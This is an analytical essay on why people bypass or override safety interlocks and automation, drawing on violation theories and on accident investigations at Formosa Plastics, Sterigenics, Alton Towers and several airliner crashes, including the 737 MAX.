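Busby and Iszatt-White write in *Rationalizing Violation* that researchers are sharply divided over whether breaking safety rules is a dangerous disorder or "a reasonable way of getting by". Bypassing the interlock for the last five degrees at Bayer was arguably both. Three theories address how such a practice becomes normal.

Rasmussen described work as taking place within boundaries set by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier methods to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to move work closer to the safety boundary.

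Having several layers of safeguards can make this drift worse, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on what people in other departments have done, which the person taking it usually cannot see. Rasmussen expected safeguards to decay under pressure to cut costs unless something, such as a safety campaign, continually counteracted that pressure.

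The British psychologist James Reason, in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, concentrated on why individuals break rules. He distinguished four types:

- Routine violations are habitual shortcuts, which flourish where nobody punishes them or rewards compliance.
- Optimising violations serve a personal goal such as excitement.
- Necessary violations occur when people cannot do the job within the rules.
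- Exceptional violations occur in unfamiliar situations.

Reason attributes necessary violations partly to how organisations learn. After each accident they forbid something else, but the job still requires the same actions. British railway rules, for instance, forbade shunters to stand between wagons that were being pushed together. Some couplings were so short that they could be joined only while the buffers were squeezed, so the shunters stood there anyway. Once people have broken a rule out of necessity, they may find the forbidden method easier and make it a habit.

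The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a flight returned safely, they accepted the damage, and it became part of the standard for judging the next case. In Vaughan's account, they did not think they were breaking rules or gambling with lives, whereas Reason's shunters knew what the rule was.

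The theories overlap, but they lead to somewhat different expectations:

| Theory | Where bypassing should be common | How it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's drift | Where pressure to save money and effort is strong and other safeguards hide the effect | It grows unless something pushes back |
| Reason's necessary violation | In tasks that a safeguard makes very difficult or impossible | It falls when someone removes the obstacle, unless it has become a habit |
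| Vaughan's normalisation | Where earlier bypasses did no harm | People accept a little more each time |

### How well they fit

Reason's necessary violation best explains how the Bayer bypass began, since the heater could not reach the required temperature. But only some operators used the bypass, and if the others could start the unit without it, it was a convenience. The explosion fits Reason's observation that a violation may be harmless in itself but leave less room for a later error. The bypass had worked in earlier start-ups, but this time the crew failed to fill and heat the vessel first, an omission the agency's investigations manager called inadvertent.

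Normalisation explains the crew's attitude, because bypassing the interlock had become an ordinary part of starting the unit. It explains the final step less well, because the operators went from feeding a vessel that was nearly hot enough to feeding an unheated one in a single start-up. There is no sign that they had gradually lowered the temperature at which they started feeding it, from 125 °C to 110 and then to 90.

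Rasmussen's theory explains how so many people contributed without seeing the whole danger. Engineers put up with a weak heater, programmers left one interlock bypassed, a supervisor left a login active and managers removed the shift supervisors. But the evidence does not show that bypassing was increasing. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had already recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks during start-up, so the practice in 2008 may have been long-standing.

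The German surveys found that bypassing was concentrated in fault-finding and setting up, which supports Reason. Operators in the 2006 study rated the added danger of a bypass much lower than inspectors did, which gives some support to Vaughan. Someone who has worked next to a bypassed guard for years without injury has reason to think it fairly safe. The inspectors were probably closer to the truth, but their ratings are also judgements rather than measurements, and they see the worst cases in their work.

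The surveys are harder to use as a test of drift because Rasmussen's theory is compatible with both an increase and a decline in bypassing, so it gains little support from either. A clear increase would have counted in its favour. Most respondents thought bypassing had declined, but this also fits the theory, since German regulators and standards bodies had been pushing back since 2006.

### The problem of hindsight

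Critics can object that researchers fit these theories to accidents after the event. Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 as evidence of drift. Nearly every company has pressure on costs, well-worn shortcuts and managers who know about some of them. A researcher who looks back from a disaster will find all of these, whether or not they made the disaster more likely. A comparison with companies that had the same habits and no disaster would help.

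Chernobyl is Reason's main example of exceptional violations. He describes operators shutting down one safety system after another. Later investigators found that the plant's procedures had allowed several of these steps and that one of the trips had never been disabled. Reason's theory easily survives this correction, because some of the operators' actions can be moved from one of its categories to another.

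*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer model that reproduces the drift when it includes the pressures Rasmussen described. This shows that the theory is coherent, but not that real companies behave this way.

Some evidence comes from outside accident investigations. Reason reports a survey of about 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, in which 56% of operators and 51% of managers used informal procedures that workers had written themselves. This supports the idea that unofficial methods are a normal part of work and that managers know about them, although these methods do not necessarily involve bypassing a safeguard.

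He also describes a test on 182 operators of a North Sea platform. Four factors together explained 64% of the differences in how much people broke rules: whether they expected to break them, whether they saw an opportunity to work in a better way, how competent they felt and how well the work was planned. Supervision and punishment explained only 20% on their own, and adding them to the other four raised the total to 67%. The result is less impressive than it looks, because saying that you expect to break rules is close to saying that you break them. It still gives reason to doubt that stricter supervision alone would stop most bypassing.

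A better test of all three theories would record bypasses first and accidents afterwards. Chemical explosions are too rare for this, but machine injuries are common enough. The German insurers counted more than 50,000 accidents a year on machines in apparent working order, and their inspectors already visit the factories. If the inspectors recorded the state of every safeguard they saw, they could check a few years later whether machines with bypassed safeguards had injured more people.

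## Emergency overrides used by people with a mistaken picture

On 23 April 2004, an operator at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, used an air hose to bypass a safety interlock on a reactor. The operator was probably at the wrong reactor. The building exploded within minutes, and five people died. An inspector who had checked every guard and valve at the factory earlier that year could easily have recorded the reactor interlocks as working.

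To override a safeguard safely, a person needs the means to do it (such as a key, a password or a hose), permission to use them, and a correct picture of the plant at that moment. A toolsetter who raises a power press with the gate open, for example, has a key and the employer's permission, but also has to know that nobody's hand is between the tools.

An employer can hand out override keys and permission months in advance, but the person using them has to find out each time what is happening at that moment, such as where workers' hands are. Overriding an interlock replaces the measurement it acts on with that person's belief about the situation.

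### Why Formosa had an emergency air hose

The main account of the Formosa explosion is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007). Formosa made the plastic PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that causes cancer, under pressure in tall reactors. One operator ran the reactors from the upper floor, where the gauges were. Between batches, another operator washed out each reactor from above, then went down to the lower floor to drain the water through valves at the bottom. An interlock held the bottom valve shut whenever the pressure inside exceeded 10 psi (about 0.7 bar), because opening it on a running reactor could pour the batch into the building.

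The hose was meant for runaway reactions. Making PVC gives off heat, and if the cooling fails, the reaction can run out of control and the pressure climbs. Operators then had to cool the reactor by hand, add a chemical that slows the reaction and let off pressure. If none of this worked, they had to connect the reactor through its bottom valve to an empty one, which gave the batch more room and helped with mixing and cooling.

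In such an emergency the pressure would be above 10 psi, so the interlock would keep the valve shut when operators needed to open it. Borden Chemical, which owned the plant until 2002, fitted quick connections to the valve's air lines so that an operator could disconnect the valve from its controls and open it with air from a separate hose. A supervisor had to authorise this but did not have to be present.

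### Why a locked valve looked like a broken one

At about 22:30 on 23 April, the operator was cleaning reactor D306 while all the other reactors in that part of the plant were making PVC. Investigators later found D306 with its top open, the pressure washer inside and the drain valve still closed. Reactor D310 was empty, with the emergency hose connected to its bottom valve. The operator had died, so the rest of this account is inference. He probably turned the wrong way at the bottom of the stairs and went to D310, which occupied the same position in its group of four reactors as D306 did in another group. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007), he opened the drain valve, then found that the bottom valve would not move.

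If the operator was sure that the reactor contained only washing water, a faulty valve was the natural explanation. The real rates are unknown, but suppose bottom valves stick in one cleaning out of 100, and operators go to the wrong reactor in one out of 1,000. In 100,000 cleanings, about 1,000 valves will fail to open because they are stuck, and about 100 because the reactor is running. An operator who blames the valve will be right ten times out of 11, but in the remaining case, forcing the valve open will be catastrophic.

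Checking whether a reactor was running was harder than it should have been. The control panels had reactor numbers and lamps for the valve positions, but nothing on the lower floor showed whether a reactor was in use. The plant had some radios, but operators on that floor did not normally carry them, so the cleaner would have had to climb the stairs to ask. When Formosa bought the plant, it had also abolished the role of group leader, which was held by experienced workers who knew when bypassing the interlock was appropriate. A single shift supervisor now covered the whole site.

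Nobody else knew about the bypass. The supervisor saw material spraying from the bottom of D310, but he had not been told about the hose. He and the operators upstairs probably thought something had broken, and they tried to slow the leak by relieving the pressure. They were still working on it when the gas ignited, up to five minutes after the release began. About 6.8 tonnes of vinyl chloride had escaped.

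Some later accounts describe the hose as a normal cleaning tool. A summary on H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, says operators routinely used it to force open the valves of reactors they were cleaning. If so, the accident would look more like the habitual bypassing at Bayer CropScience. But the summary gets basic facts wrong, such as wrongly saying that the supervisor died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board documented only one earlier unauthorised use, though there could have been others, because using the hose left no trace.

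### What Formosa had already learned

In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, opened the top of one reactor for cleaning, went downstairs and drained the one next to it. About 3.6 tonnes of vinyl chloride escaped but did not ignite. The plant then locked its drain valves and gave only supervisors the keys. The managers at Illiopolis heard about the accident but changed nothing, because their drain valves, unlike those at Baton Rouge, had interlocks.

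In February 2004, an operator at Formosa's Illiopolis plant mistakenly emptied a running reactor into another tank by using the emergency hose to bypass the interlock without a supervisor's permission. The tank's relief device opened and released vinyl chloride into the air. Formosa retrained its operators in the rules for the hose and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but had still not agreed on a design when the plant exploded on 23 April.

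Twelve years earlier, in 1992, Borden's hazard analysis team had recommended replacing the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, and requiring a supervisor to witness every interlock bypass. Borden did neither. In 1999 another team considered the accidental emptying of a running reactor, which had happened before, and accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient protection. But anyone could use the hose, so the interlock protected the plant only as long as people followed the procedure.

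### A password at Sterigenics

The operator at Illiopolis was able to use the override but was not authorized to. Four months later, at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, someone who had both access and authorization made a similar mistake.

The plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a gas that can burn at any concentration in air above 2.6%. During sterilisation the chamber typically contained about 40%. A pump then removed some of the gas, and "gas washes" removed most of the rest by repeatedly filling the chamber with nitrogen or air and pumping it out. When an operator opened the door a little, a vent at the back carried the remaining traces to an oxidizer, which destroyed them with an open flame to meet California's air quality rules.

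At the plant described in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), staff could abort a cycle by pressing a button, but any other change to the sequence required a manager's password. On 19 August 2004, two maintenance technicians tested Chamber 7, which had signalled a gas supply fault during the night, and found nothing wrong. They then ran a final calibration cycle with 57 kg of gas and no products in the chamber. They were eager to return the chamber to service and asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the washes. He agreed and told one of them the password.

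They all believed that the washes only removed gas that the products had absorbed. An empty chamber would therefore not need washing, because the pump would already have removed the gas. The first pumping actually removed only 55 to 60% of the gas, whether or not the chamber held products. About 23 kg remained, at a concentration the investigators estimated at 18%.

When the technician opened the door, the vent drew the gas towards the flame. The gas ignited, and the flame ran back through the duct and blew up the chamber. One of the doors, weighing about 1.8 tonnes, hit a wall and came to rest about 23 metres away. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked near the chambers, but by luck nobody was there at the time.

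The supervisor's belief was common. Of the ten employees whom investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew how much gas the pump left behind. A training session in 1997 had covered it, though without mentioning empty chambers, and the company hired the supervisor after that. Senior staff told investigators that they had assumed he knew enough to make such decisions alone. They had given him authority without checking his understanding, and no instrument made up for what he did not know:

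- The chamber had pressure sensors but no gas monitor, so nobody could see how much ethylene oxide remained. Sterigenics had suitable monitors on some of its other sterilisers.
- The door interlocks also relied on pressure and could be overridden with a password.
- The ventilation system mixed each part of chamber air with four parts of cleaner air. That would reduce 18% to about 3.6%, which still burns.
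- No device could divert gas before it reached the flame or stop a flame travelling back.

The company had also been warned. In 1997 an operator at a sister plant in Vernon, near Los Angeles, confused two chambers, opened one in mid-cycle and caused an explosion. Investigators recommended gas monitoring and other controls throughout the company. Officials thought the same accident could not happen in Ontario, where automatic controls kept the doors shut during a cycle. Formosa's managers had dismissed the warning from Baton Rouge for much the same reason. Both companies relied on an interlock and overlooked how easily their own staff could bypass it.

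### Are authorised people enough?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that a proper bypass policy, combined with physically restricting the hoses to authorised people, would likely have prevented the fatal explosion at Illiopolis. A supervisor who had to bring a key might have noticed the number on the reactor, or asked upstairs whether it was running.

But a second person helps only by checking something the first person has not. In May 2005, a year after the explosion, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had two locks on every bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator the other. Company policy required the control room operator to hand over the key without leaving the control room. The cleaning operator took it to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and emptied a running batch, releasing about 1.1 tonnes of vinyl chloride. By handing over the key, the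 control room operator had confirmed that a reactor was ready to drain, but had not checked that the cleaning operator was at that reactor.

Several qualified people can also share the same mistake. At the Alton Towers theme park in England, engineers were authorised to override the control system of the Smiler rollercoaster, which normally stopped a train before it could enter an occupied section of track. On 2 June 2015 they repaired a fault and added a fifth train to the four already running. An empty test train then failed to get round a loop and rolled back into a dip. When the system stopped a train carrying 16 passengers behind it, the engineers thought the stop was left over from the earlier fault. They didn't realise that there were now five trains and believed the track was clear, so they overrode the stop and sent the passengers' train into the stationary one. Two young women later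 had partial leg amputations.

In *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited*, Chambers (2016), the judge who sentenced the park's operator, blamed the lack of a structured system of work rather than the individual engineers. He said the company should have had written procedures, a single person in charge and an organised check of the track before every reset. The control room's camera pictures would have shown the stranded train, but nobody looked at them.

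| | Access | Authority | Correct understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiopolis, April 2004 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Sterigenics, August 2004 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delaware City, 2005 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Smiler, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |

These accidents refute the claim that authorisation is enough, even if authorised people usually override safeguards correctly.

### Would it have been safer to have no override?

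In *Lessons Learned From the Deadly Formosa Explosion* (2024), a podcast from the trade magazine Chemical Processing, one presenter argued for an interlock that nobody could bypass while the reactor was under pressure. Such an interlock would have prevented the deaths at Illiopolis, because without the hose the operator would have had to go and find out why the valve was stuck.

The hose was built for a runaway reaction, when operators could use it to connect the reactor to an empty one. Without it, the pressure might have risen until a rupture disc and a relief valve opened and vented the gas outdoors. Borden wanted to avoid such a release, which it would have had to report to the authorities, and to do so it accepted an easy way of causing a release indoors. A cloud of vinyl chloride outdoors is dangerous too, and about 70 households lived within a mile. But the relief devices were there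 to keep the reactor from bursting, so the hose was not the last protection against that.

On that evidence, having no hose would probably have been safer than having an uncontrolled one. How much safer depends on how often operators needed the emergency transfer and whether it worked, which the investigators did not report. A hose that worked only with the drain valve closed might have been better than either. It would have stopped the April release and still allowed the emergency transfer to an empty reactor, which did not require an open drain valve. It would not have stopped the February transfer into the wrong tank, for which the supervisor's key was a better remedy.

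The case for removing the override is stronger at Sterigenics. The abort button already handled emergencies, and it still ran the gas washes before ending the cycle. If no one had been able to skip the washes, the technicians' work would have taken somewhat longer.

A general ban is harder to sustain, as the American nuclear regulator found after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, during which operators at times did not understand the reactor's condition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), dated 1 April, told plants to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety features "without sufficient cause". Four days later, *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) dropped those words, which made the prohibition absolute. Sixteen days after that, on 21 April, *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception to protect the reactor vessel, which has to stay within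 pressure and temperature limits.

The first version would not have restrained people with a mistaken picture, because such people always seem to have sufficient cause. The flat ban depended on the automatic action always being right, but pilots have sometimes had good reason to override automation that was wrong. An exception tied to a physical condition avoids both problems if people can measure that condition, which nobody could do in chamber 7. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Sterigenics consider gas monitors connected to alarms and interlocks. With a monitor, the supervisor could have seen a reading of about 18% before he gave out the password.

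## Overriding a protection that is itself wrong: pilots and flight automation

Sometimes the safeguard itself is wrong, unlike the gas washes that the Sterigenics supervisor let his technicians skip, which would have worked as intended. An override is justified if the safeguard is acting on false data or in a situation its designers did not plan for, and if obeying it is more dangerous than overriding it. An interlock that stops a press from lifting its tools off a trapped hand meets both conditions. The terrain alerts that Alaskan pilots silenced on clear days met only the first, since an unnecessary alert is irritating but does no direct harm.

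Aircraft provide some of the best-documented cases, because flight recorders store what the sensors measured and what the pilots did with the controls.

### Limits that give way and limits that hold

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. Small vanes on the outside of the aircraft measure this angle, called the angle of attack. Flight envelope protection is software that resists or blocks commands that would take an aircraft outside the angles, speeds and loads at which it can fly safely.

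The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes how flight control protections work on the Airbus A321. The pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In Normal Law, the usual mode, the computers apply every protection. After certain failures, the computers switch to Alternate Law, which keeps only some protections, or to Direct Law, which has none.

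The stall protection in Normal Law uses two angles of attack, AlphaProt and the higher AlphaMax. Once the aircraft reaches AlphaProt, the stick position determines the angle of attack. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers return the aircraft to AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers let the angle rise to AlphaMax but no further.

AlphaMax is a hard limit, which holds until a failure or a person switches the protection off. Pilots can override a soft limit by using more force on the controls. When a pilot banks a Boeing 777 past 35 degrees, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and keep rolling.

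The best argument for hard limits is that people panic. With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. The argument for soft limits is that sensors fail and designers cannot foresee every emergency. With a soft limit, a pilot who realises that the protection is wrong can push through it without first working out which computer to switch off. But a mistaken pilot can override a soft limit just as easily. Which design is safer therefore depends partly on whether protections or frightened pilots are wrong more often.

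### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors and one good one

Lufthansa flight 1829 left Bilbao for Munich on the morning of 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The A321 had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit. According to Airbus's analysis, two of the sensors froze in position eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35 °C.

They stuck at about 4.5 degrees. This was harmless at first, but AlphaProt and AlphaMax both fall as an aircraft speeds up. By 08:03, AlphaProt had dropped to 4.2 degrees, so the stuck readings falsely indicated to the computers that the aircraft was close to a stall. The pilots noticed the stall limits rising unusually fast on the speed display, and the co-pilot switched off the autopilot to lower the nose slightly. With the autopilot off, the protection acts at AlphaProt instead of one degree above it, so it took effect immediately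 and pushed the nose down.

The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet.

At this point the crew had not switched off any data unit. Full back stick worked because AlphaMax, at 5.8 degrees when the trouble began, was still above the false reading. At a higher speed, AlphaMax might not have been above it. Airbus warned a month later that in such a case even full back stick might fail to stop the descent.

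The third sensor was still working, but the computers rejected it. They compared each reading with the average of all three and discarded any that was too far from it. This method catches one bad sensor, but if two fail in the same way, it rejects the good one. Suppose two sensors are stuck at angle *a* and the third correctly reads *b*. The average is (2*a* + *b*) ÷ 3, so each stuck sensor differs from it by a third of the gap between *a* and *b*, and the good sensor by two thirds.

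The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew checked their airspeed against the handbook's figures for engine power and nose angle and concluded it was correct, but found no procedure for their situation. They also exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who had automatically received the readings of all three sensors at 08:11. The technicians first suggested turning off unit 3, which had the working sensor. This changed nothing because the computers had already rejected that unit, so the crew turned it back on.

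At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and soon added that turning off unit 2 might be enough. The crew turned it off at 08:59. With one unit rejected and another off, the aircraft changed to Alternate Law, which ended the stall protection. The captain could then stop pulling, about 54 minutes after levelling off, and the autopilot worked again.

In December 2014, Airbus advised crews in this situation to turn off two of the three units, and EASA, the European air safety regulator, made the procedure mandatory the next day. EASA's *A318/A319/A320/A321 Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) already included a procedure for blocked sensors that kept one unit on and turned two off. BFU does not explain why the Lufthansa crew found nothing suitable. A later rule published by the U.S. Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors, which is a better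 remedy because crews are less likely to need the override.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: one fault, three crews

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older model, so that pilots would not need simulator training. If the angle of attack was high while a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the wing-like surface at the tail.

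KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, found the design of MCAS inadequate in its final report on the first of two fatal crashes. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, although Boeing had originally limited it to 0.6. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later.

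Pulling back on the control column had previously interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was operating because it would have prevented MCAS from working. In effect, pilots could no longer override the automatic trim by pulling back and had to switch it off. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the flight manual or the training.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the left control column shook throughout to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand that the stabiliser was moving without their command. They then disconnected its electric motor with two cutout switches, adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel and landed safely.

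The following morning another crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. Between 06:25 and 06:31, MCAS acted 21 times, and the captain kept trimming the nose back up, usually for three to nine seconds at a time. Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, one of several faults caused by the bad sensor. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

The captain then handed over control. In the final minute, automatic trim lowered the nose for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed upwards for only about ten. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force but could no longer hold the aircraft level, and all 189 people on board died.

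The first officer's short corrections were arguably worse than none. Each one reset MCAS without undoing its last movement, so the errors accumulated. KNKT lists three things that would have worked: leaving the electric trim switches alone, holding them long enough to restore the balance, or using the cutout switches. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS probably could not have worked out that leaving the trim switches alone would help.

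The third crew's experience shows that finding the right switch may not be enough, because switching off an automatic system does not reverse what it has already done. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after a sensor fault again set off MCAS. Ethiopian investigators reported the following month that the crew had used the cutout switches but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, which increases air pressure on the tail and makes the trim wheel harder to turn. Shortly before the crash, the recorder registered electric trim again, followed by another MCAS activation.

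Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a change in flight within three seconds and trim away the extra force. The flight 610 captain pulled on the column in under two seconds, but he made his first electric trim input only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. The runaway stabiliser checklist, which included using the cutout switches, described continuous movement. MCAS stopped and started, so the pilots had little reason to connect its behaviour with the checklist.

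The crew who saved their flight by overriding the automation also failed to pass on what they had learned. They reported disagreements between the airspeed and altitude displays, but left out the shaking column and their use of the cutout switches. Lion Air's duty manager treated the event as a routine fault, although KNKT considered it a serious incident that required an investigation. Engineers cleared the aircraft for its next flight with the fault still present.

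### AirAsia 8501: an override to stop a message

Indonesia AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, left Surabaya for Singapore on 28 December 2014 with 162 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) traces the crash to a cracked solder joint in the device that limits how far the rudder can move. The fault was minor, because even if the device failed completely, the limit would stay where it was and the autopilot and other protections would keep working.

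But the fault kept coming back, setting off a chime and a warning light four times between 06:01 and 06:16. After each of the first three warnings, the pilots followed the on-screen instructions and used overhead buttons to switch two flight computers off and on, one at a time. After the fourth, they did something else, and one computer lost power, followed 17 seconds later by the other. The loss of power disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, changed the aircraft to Alternate Law and let the rudder move two degrees to the left.

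KNKT concluded that somebody had probably pulled the computers' circuit breakers and pushed them back in. The recorder showed power returning to both computers, and although an electrical fault can make a breaker pop out, only a person can push it back in. The recording also resembled one from three days earlier, when the same aircraft had the same fault on the ground and an engineer reset the breakers. The captain had watched and asked whether he could do this himself. The engineer said he could when the instruction appeared on the screen.

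On the fatal flight, the screen did not display an instruction to reset these breakers, and the handbook was ambiguous. It limited in-flight resets to a list that did not include them, but also said that before taking action on other computers, the crew must "fully understand the consequences". Someone who had seen the reset work on the ground could easily believe that he understood them. The phrase has the same weakness as "without sufficient cause" in the first Three Mile Island bulletin.

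The aircraft rolled left at six degrees per second for nine seconds, reaching 54 degrees before the first officer responded. He then pulled back on his stick. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet and stalled, and he kept pulling for most of the descent. The captain's order to "pull down" made things worse, because the first officer pulled harder whenever he heard it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

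In Normal Law, pulling the stick fully back would have raised the wing's angle of attack to AlphaMax and no further, so the stall protection would probably have prevented the stall. This is strong evidence for hard limits. But relying on such limits also had a drawback, because the airline had not trained these pilots to recover an A320 from an extreme attitude. According to the training manual, the automation "eliminates the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained".

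The breakers alone did not make the crash inevitable, because pilots can fly an A320 in Alternate Law. The override was still unjustified, because the crew gave up important protections to get rid of a nuisance. Silencing the chime would have been much safer. In a simulator, the emergency cancel button silenced it, but the manual reserved that button for false warnings, and the crew had no approved procedure for silencing a genuine warning that kept returning.

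### Northwest 255: a silent warning with no known cause

Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit on 16 August 1987 with its wing flaps and slats retracted, so it could barely climb. It hit a light pole and crashed, killing 154 people on board and two on the ground. A warning should have sounded as the engines reached take-off power, but the cockpit recording contains none. Its absence does not by itself show that someone disabled the warning.

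NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, with the lack of a take-off warning as a contributing factor. Investigators traced the missing warning using the stall warnings on the cockpit recording. Each pilot had a spoken stall warning, and the two together produced an echo. The recording had no echo, so only the first officer's was working. The captain's stall warning shared a power supply with the take-off warning. The warning unit had not registered an internal fault and its wiring was intact, which left the P-40 circuit breaker as the remaining possible cause.

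The crash had damaged the breaker too badly to show whether it had been open. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to the FAA, considers three explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pulled the breaker to stop nuisance warnings | It also powered several other warnings that might have annoyed the crew | The recorder picked up no nuisance warning in the last 32 minutes, and no evidence showed that anyone had touched the breaker |
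| An electrical overload opened it | The first officer spent at most two seconds checking the breaker panels | No other trace of an overload |
| It looked closed but passed no current | Its contact was heavily tarnished, and two similar breakers had failed this way | The manufacturer knew of no working breaker that had suddenly done so |

The take-off warning had worked a few hours earlier at Saginaw, so any deliberate bypass must have happened after that. Investigators could not establish any of the three explanations, so Flight 255 is not evidence that pilots disable warnings. The evidence in the AirAsia case is much stronger because the recorder captured power returning and investigators could compare it with a known breaker reset.

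Nearly every pilot who testified about the Detroit crash said they had at some time reset a breaker to restore a system, so the idea on the AirAsia flight was not unusual. FAA's *Identification and Manipulation of Circuit Breakers During Abnormal or Emergency Situations*, a 2018 safety alert, advises crews to pull a breaker only when the aircraft's manual directs it, because many breakers power more than their labels indicate. But the FAA issued the alert because pilots had been unable to find or pull breakers when they needed to. In 2007, nine seconds before his jet crashed into Lake Michigan, a captain who was losing control of it said he was trying to pull the autopilot breakers.

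### Legal permission to break the rules

American law lets pilots (14 CFR 91.3) and reactor operators (10 CFR 50.54(x)) depart from certain rules in an emergency. The reactor rule dates from 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident.

| | Pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An emergency in flight that requires immediate action | An emergency in which the public's health and safety immediately need protection |
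| What they may depart from | Any rule in the same part of the aviation regulations | A licence condition or technical specification |
| How far they may go | As far as the emergency requires | Reasonable action, if no permitted action that would protect people adequately is immediately apparent |
| Who decides | The pilot in command | At least a licensed senior operator, who must approve the action beforehand |
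| Reporting | In writing, if the FAA asks | To the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour |

The reactor rule is stricter, partly because a control room usually has a second qualified person and more time. If investigators discover a permitted alternative a month later, the operators may still have acted lawfully, because the rule sensibly excludes alternatives that were not "immediately apparent" to them.

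Neither rule governed the Indonesian, German or Ethiopian flights, but the rules' conditions are still useful for judging what the crews did. The Lufthansa captain and the first Lion Air crew would have met the first condition, because they faced a danger that needed prompt action. The AirAsia crew would not have met it, because they had a repeated message but their aircraft was flying normally.

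The automatic reporting requirement for reactors is also valuable. If the first Lion Air crew had been obliged to report within an hour that they had switched off the electric trim, and why, somebody might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

### Can anyone tell at the time?

A pilot can rarely be certain that a protection is wrong, but does not always need to be. How confident the pilot should be before overriding it depends on how much worse it would be to override a correct protection than to obey a wrong one. If it would be nine times as bad, the pilot should override only when the chance that the protection is wrong exceeds 90%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). If both mistakes would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

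By this standard, the Lufthansa captain needed very little confidence to pull the stick fully back, because the computers would still have limited the wing's angle of attack to AlphaMax if the sensors had been right. Turning off a data unit was riskier because it removed the stall protection, but by then the crew were flying level and had time to seek advice. The first Lion Air crew could also act with some doubt, since they kept manual control of the stabiliser after cutting off the motor. On the AirAsia flight, the possible benefit of pulling the breakers was an end to the chimes, so even a small chance of losing the autopilot and protections was a good reason not to pull them.

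Pilots also do not have to understand the cause of a fault before overriding the automation. The Lufthansa captain did not yet know about the frozen sensors when he stopped the descent, and the first Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. Both crews could see that the aircraft was doing something harmful that they had not asked for. Recognising this is easier than diagnosing a fault, although the crew of flight 610 did not do so in time.

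Confidence alone is poor evidence, as the operator at Formosa Plastics was probably sure that his reactor was empty. Information from a source other than the suspect sensor is better. The Lufthansa crew had their airspeed check and, later, the third sensor's readings. On the Lion Air aircraft, the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 21 degrees, more than twice the threshold for an alert that Boeing had meant to be standard. A software error had tied the alert to an optional display that only about a fifth of airlines bought, so neither Lion Air crew saw it. The alert did not prescribe any action, but it would have pointed to the sensors.

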